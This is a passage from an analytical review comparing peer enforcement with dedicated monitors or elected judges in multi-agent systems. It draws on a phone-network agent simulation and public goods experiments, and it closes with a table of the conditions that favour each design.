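- *Shared reputation.* An agent that knows nothing about a phone also asks its neighbours. Malicious agents always reply with criticism, and utility agents do not reply, because messages use battery.
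- *Police.* Special agents join groups, always share, and fine any member that cheats. The fine is three times what the cheat gained.

The populations had 200, 400 or 800 agents, and police made up between 0.5% and 5% of them. The 468 settings differed in population size, share of police, mix of agents and crowding, and each was run 50 times. The main measure was average energy use, including the energy spent on enforcement.

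Private experience reduced energy use, and so did police at 1% or more of the population. Shared reputation increased it above the level with no enforcement. Police at 5% used more energy than police at 1%, 2% or 3%, but did not reduce cheating significantly further.

A small number of dedicated monitors thus outperformed both peer methods. But the police could impose fines, while ordinary agents could only refuse to cooperate, which would have little effect on a cheat that rarely met the same partner twice. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of dedicated monitors from the benefit of fines. A fairer test would let a peer's complaint lead to the same fine.

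Part of the saving may have come not from monitoring but from the police downloading and sharing pieces of files they didn't need themselves. A fine of three times the gain deters an agent only if it expects to pay in more than a third of cases. With 20 phones in range and police at 1% of the population, the chance that at least one of the 20 is a police agent is only about 18%. Some utility agents may still have been deterred, because they judged the risk from their own past fines and may have overestimated it.

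Shared reputation failed partly because of the setting. Messages used a lot of energy compared with what sharing could save, and in populations with many honest agents, sharing prevented very little cheating. This matters less on a marketing platform, where sending a short message takes little effort compared with checking an advertisement.

The other, more general cause is that agents at first believed sources they did not know, so malicious agents could discredit honest ones before anyone had evidence against the accusers. The method of identifying unreliable sources needs repeated dealings between the same agents, and these became rarer as the population grew. A phone with 20 random neighbours has about a 10% chance of being in range of a particular former partner in a population of 200, and about a 2.5% chance in a population of 800.

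Energy use also depended more on the mix of agents than on any other factor tested. The choice of enforcement method accounted for about 24% of the variation in the main comparison. An operator that knows little about its agents should be cautious about copying the best percentage of police from this simulation. Balke and colleagues tested each method alone and did not test a mixed design in which peers report and police decide.

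### Giving peers and authorities the same powers

Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment But Does Not Increase Cooperation*, avoided the problem with the fines. They had 240 students play a public goods game in 48 groups of five for 30 rounds.

In each round, four members received 20 tokens each and chose how many to contribute to a common pool. For each token contributed, all five members of the group received 0.4 tokens, so the group received 2 tokens in total but the contributor had a net loss of 0.6. The fifth member, called the authority, also received this payout but could not contribute.

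In half of the groups, the four contributors could then punish one another. In the other half, only the authority could punish, and a random draw decided who held that role. Under both systems, one unit of punishment took three tokens from the target. Fischer and colleagues also matched the total cost, the total budget for punishment and the maximum punishment one person could receive. The main remaining difference was whether four people or one had the power to punish.

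They also varied the accuracy of the evidence. Members saw each contribution correctly every time, 75% of the time or 50% of the time. Otherwise they saw a random other amount. There were eight groups for each combination of punishment system and accuracy.

Contributions, punishment and overall earnings did not differ significantly between the two systems with perfect information or at 50% accuracy. At 75%, peers punished more in the first 15 rounds ($p=0.027$) and contributed more in the last 15 ($p=0.046$). The $p$-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the systems worked equally well.

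Fischer and colleagues also describe early earnings at 75% accuracy as significantly lower under peer punishment, but in their table the difference for the first 15 rounds is not significant ($p = 0.142$). The two significant results are weak evidence as well, because about two of the table's 18 comparisons would pass its 10% threshold by chance even if the systems were identical. However, with only eight groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed real differences.

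The two systems differed more clearly in whom they punished. Peers sometimes punished members who had contributed more than average, whereas the authorities did not tend to do so. The equivalent in a marketing system would be penalising a firm for being unusually honest, which a rival might want to do.

Better targeting did not make the authorities more effective overall. With perfect information, punished low contributors raised their next contribution by about 2.5 tokens more than unpunished ones under peer punishment, and by 2.3 more under an authority. At 50% accuracy, the difference was 1.1 tokens under peer punishment and almost zero under an authority. The authorities also punished less systematically as the information got worse. In both systems, contributions fell in the long run when information was noisy, so giving one person all the power to punish did not make up for poor information.

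The earlier experiments that Fischer and colleagues review also have conflicting results. Carpenter and colleagues, and Nosenzo and Sefton, found higher contributions when peers could punish than when only one randomly chosen person could. O'Gorman and colleagues found similar cooperation under both systems, but peers spent more on punishment and left the group worse off. Punishment was cheap in the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues and expensive in the one by O'Gorman and colleagues. This might explain part of the conflict, because several peers can punish the same offence, and this duplication wastes more when each punishment costs more.

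A single punisher also makes results less predictable, because nobody else can step in if that person is unwilling to spend anything on punishment. When several peers can punish, the others can make up for one inactive member.

### Letting people choose between peers and a judge

A random draw is an odd way to choose a judge. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, let people elect one, and let them decide whether they wanted a judge at all. Their two main treatments had 256 participants, mostly students, in 22 groups of nine to 12. Half of the participants chose among four systems at the start of each of 20 rounds:

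- no punishment;
- punishment by peers;
- punishment by peers, after members said how much everyone should contribute;
- punishment by a judge elected each round, after members said how much everyone should contribute.

Members saw the average of these requests before they contributed, but nobody had to follow it. A unit of punishment cost one point and took three from the target. Peers paid for the punishments they imposed, while members of groups with a judge shared the cost.

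Almost nobody chose peer punishment without the requests. After a few rounds, nearly everyone had moved to one of the two systems with requests, about 55% under a judge and 45% under peers. Agreement within groups was strong. All or most members chose the judge in five of the 11 groups, and at least two-thirds chose peers in the other six. The experiment therefore does not show a general preference for judges or peers.

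Contributions started at about 90% of the maximum in both systems and soon came close to 100%. The judge system started faster, achieving roughly 80% of the possible gains from cooperation in the first round. From the fourth round, both systems were significantly more efficient than no punishment.

The judges and the peers made different mistakes:

| Contribution | Punished by peers | Punished by the judge |
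|---|---|---|
| Below the group average | 96% | 65% |
| At or above the average | 8.1% | 2.6% |

The judges let many small shortfalls pass, which explains most of the difference in the first row. The second row matters more for honest agents. If ten of every 100 contributions were below average, then at these rates 43% of the contributions punished by peers would be average or above, compared with 27% of those punished by a judge. Peers also imposed heavier punishments on those who contributed too little.

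The requests mattered much more under peer punishment than under a judge. When Fehr and Williams removed them in another treatment, cooperation and efficiency under peer punishment were significantly lower over the first 12 rounds ($p=0.005$ and $p=0.020$, respectively). Under a judge, the effect disappeared after about three rounds. By the last five rounds, about 70% of participants had chosen the judge and 30% peers. When members have not agreed on a standard, peers may each punish according to their own, whereas a judge can supply a consistent one.

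An open agent system can publish its norms in advance, so its peers can start with a standard. But even if the norms ban misleading claims, agents can still disagree about which claims are misleading, whereas the students only had to agree on a number.

Part of the success came from who joined. Participants who had been generous in earlier rounds moved first to the systems with punishment and requests, and they elected generous judges. To measure this effect, Fehr and Williams assigned the other half of the participants to systems, copying the movements of those who had chosen freely.

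Both systems started worse under assignment than under free choice. In rounds four to six, groups with a judge were significantly more efficient than groups without punishment ($p=0.049$), but groups with peer punishment were not ($p=0.13$). After round 12, cooperation and efficiency were as high under assignment as under free choice. This is modest evidence that a judge establishes cooperation faster and that well-coordinated peers catch up.

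How a judge is chosen may matter more than having one. Fehr and Williams contrast their results with an experiment by Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, who permanently assigned one participant to punish. Many of these punishers punished people who had contributed more than average, and participants preferred peer punishment. Baldassarri and Grossman found that people cooperated more under an elected punisher than under a randomly chosen one, although the two behaved very similarly. The results achieved with elected judges may therefore not carry over to a dedicated monitor that an operator imposes on its members.

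### From students to software agents

Experiments with students make peer monitoring look more effective than it would be among self-interested software agents, because many people will pay to punish a free rider even when they gain nothing by it. Fehr and Williams's participants punished nearly all low contributors without any reward for doing so. But Dasgupta and Musolesi's learning agents punished only when they gained from it, so an operator could not rely on software peers in the same way.

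The experimental conditions also favoured the judge. Members could see how generous each candidate had been, and they could replace a bad judge a round later. Agents on an open platform would find it harder to tell whether a proposed monitor was impartial, particularly if it had behaved well only to win the position. In both experiments, the judge or authority also earned more when the group cooperated, so its interests were close to the group's. A commercial operator's interests may differ, for instance if its largest advertiser is also its worst offender.

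For language-model agents, Ye and Steinhardt's simulations only partially compare peer and dedicated monitoring, because their verifier waited for peers' reports instead of looking for violations itself. A direct test could use the same agents, norms and sanctions for both designs and allow each the same amount of computation. It should include attempts at collusion, which none of the comparisons above was built to test.

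### Which conditions favour which design

Some of the conditions in the table have opposing effects. High turnover, for example, favours a dedicated monitor, but it also gives a short-lived agent little chance to learn whether that monitor is trustworthy. The evidence in each row comes from a simplified setting, and the table marks where the reasoning goes beyond the published results.

| Condition | Design it favours | Evidence |
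|---|---|---|
| Detection is cheap for a central monitor, which can watch many interactions at once | Dedicated | Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove this when each unit of enforcement effort does enough harm to offenders. Balke and colleagues found that a small police force did better than a larger one. |
| Detection is expensive for a central monitor, but peers see offences in their ordinary dealings | Peers, perhaps with a limited central role | In the model, weak enforcers need help from the community. Private experience also saved energy in the phone simulation without any police. |
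| Evidence is noisy | Neither clearly | Fischer and colleagues found few differences, and those could be due to chance. Peers punished some high contributors, while authorities punished less systematically as noise increased. |
| Agents come and go quickly | Dedicated, if the monitor stays and can act before they leave | This follows from the model's equations when the enforcer is more patient than the producers. No experiment described here varied turnover. |
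| The same agents meet repeatedly | Peers | Repeated dealings let agents learn whom to avoid and whose reports to trust. Shared reputation did worse in larger phone networks, where such meetings were rarer. |
| Only the central monitor can impose a serious sanction | Dedicated | Police with fines outperformed peers that could only refuse to cooperate. With equal powers, students cooperated about equally under both designs. |
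| Members can choose and replace the monitor | Dedicated, by a small margin | Fehr and Williams found a faster start and fewer wrongful punishments under elected judges, but peers with an agreed norm cooperated just as much. |
| Members cannot choose the monitor and have reason to distrust it | Peers | Participants preferred peers to a permanently assigned authority in the experiment by Nicklisch and colleagues. In other experiments, randomly chosen authorities did no better than peers at sustaining cooperation, and sometimes worse. |
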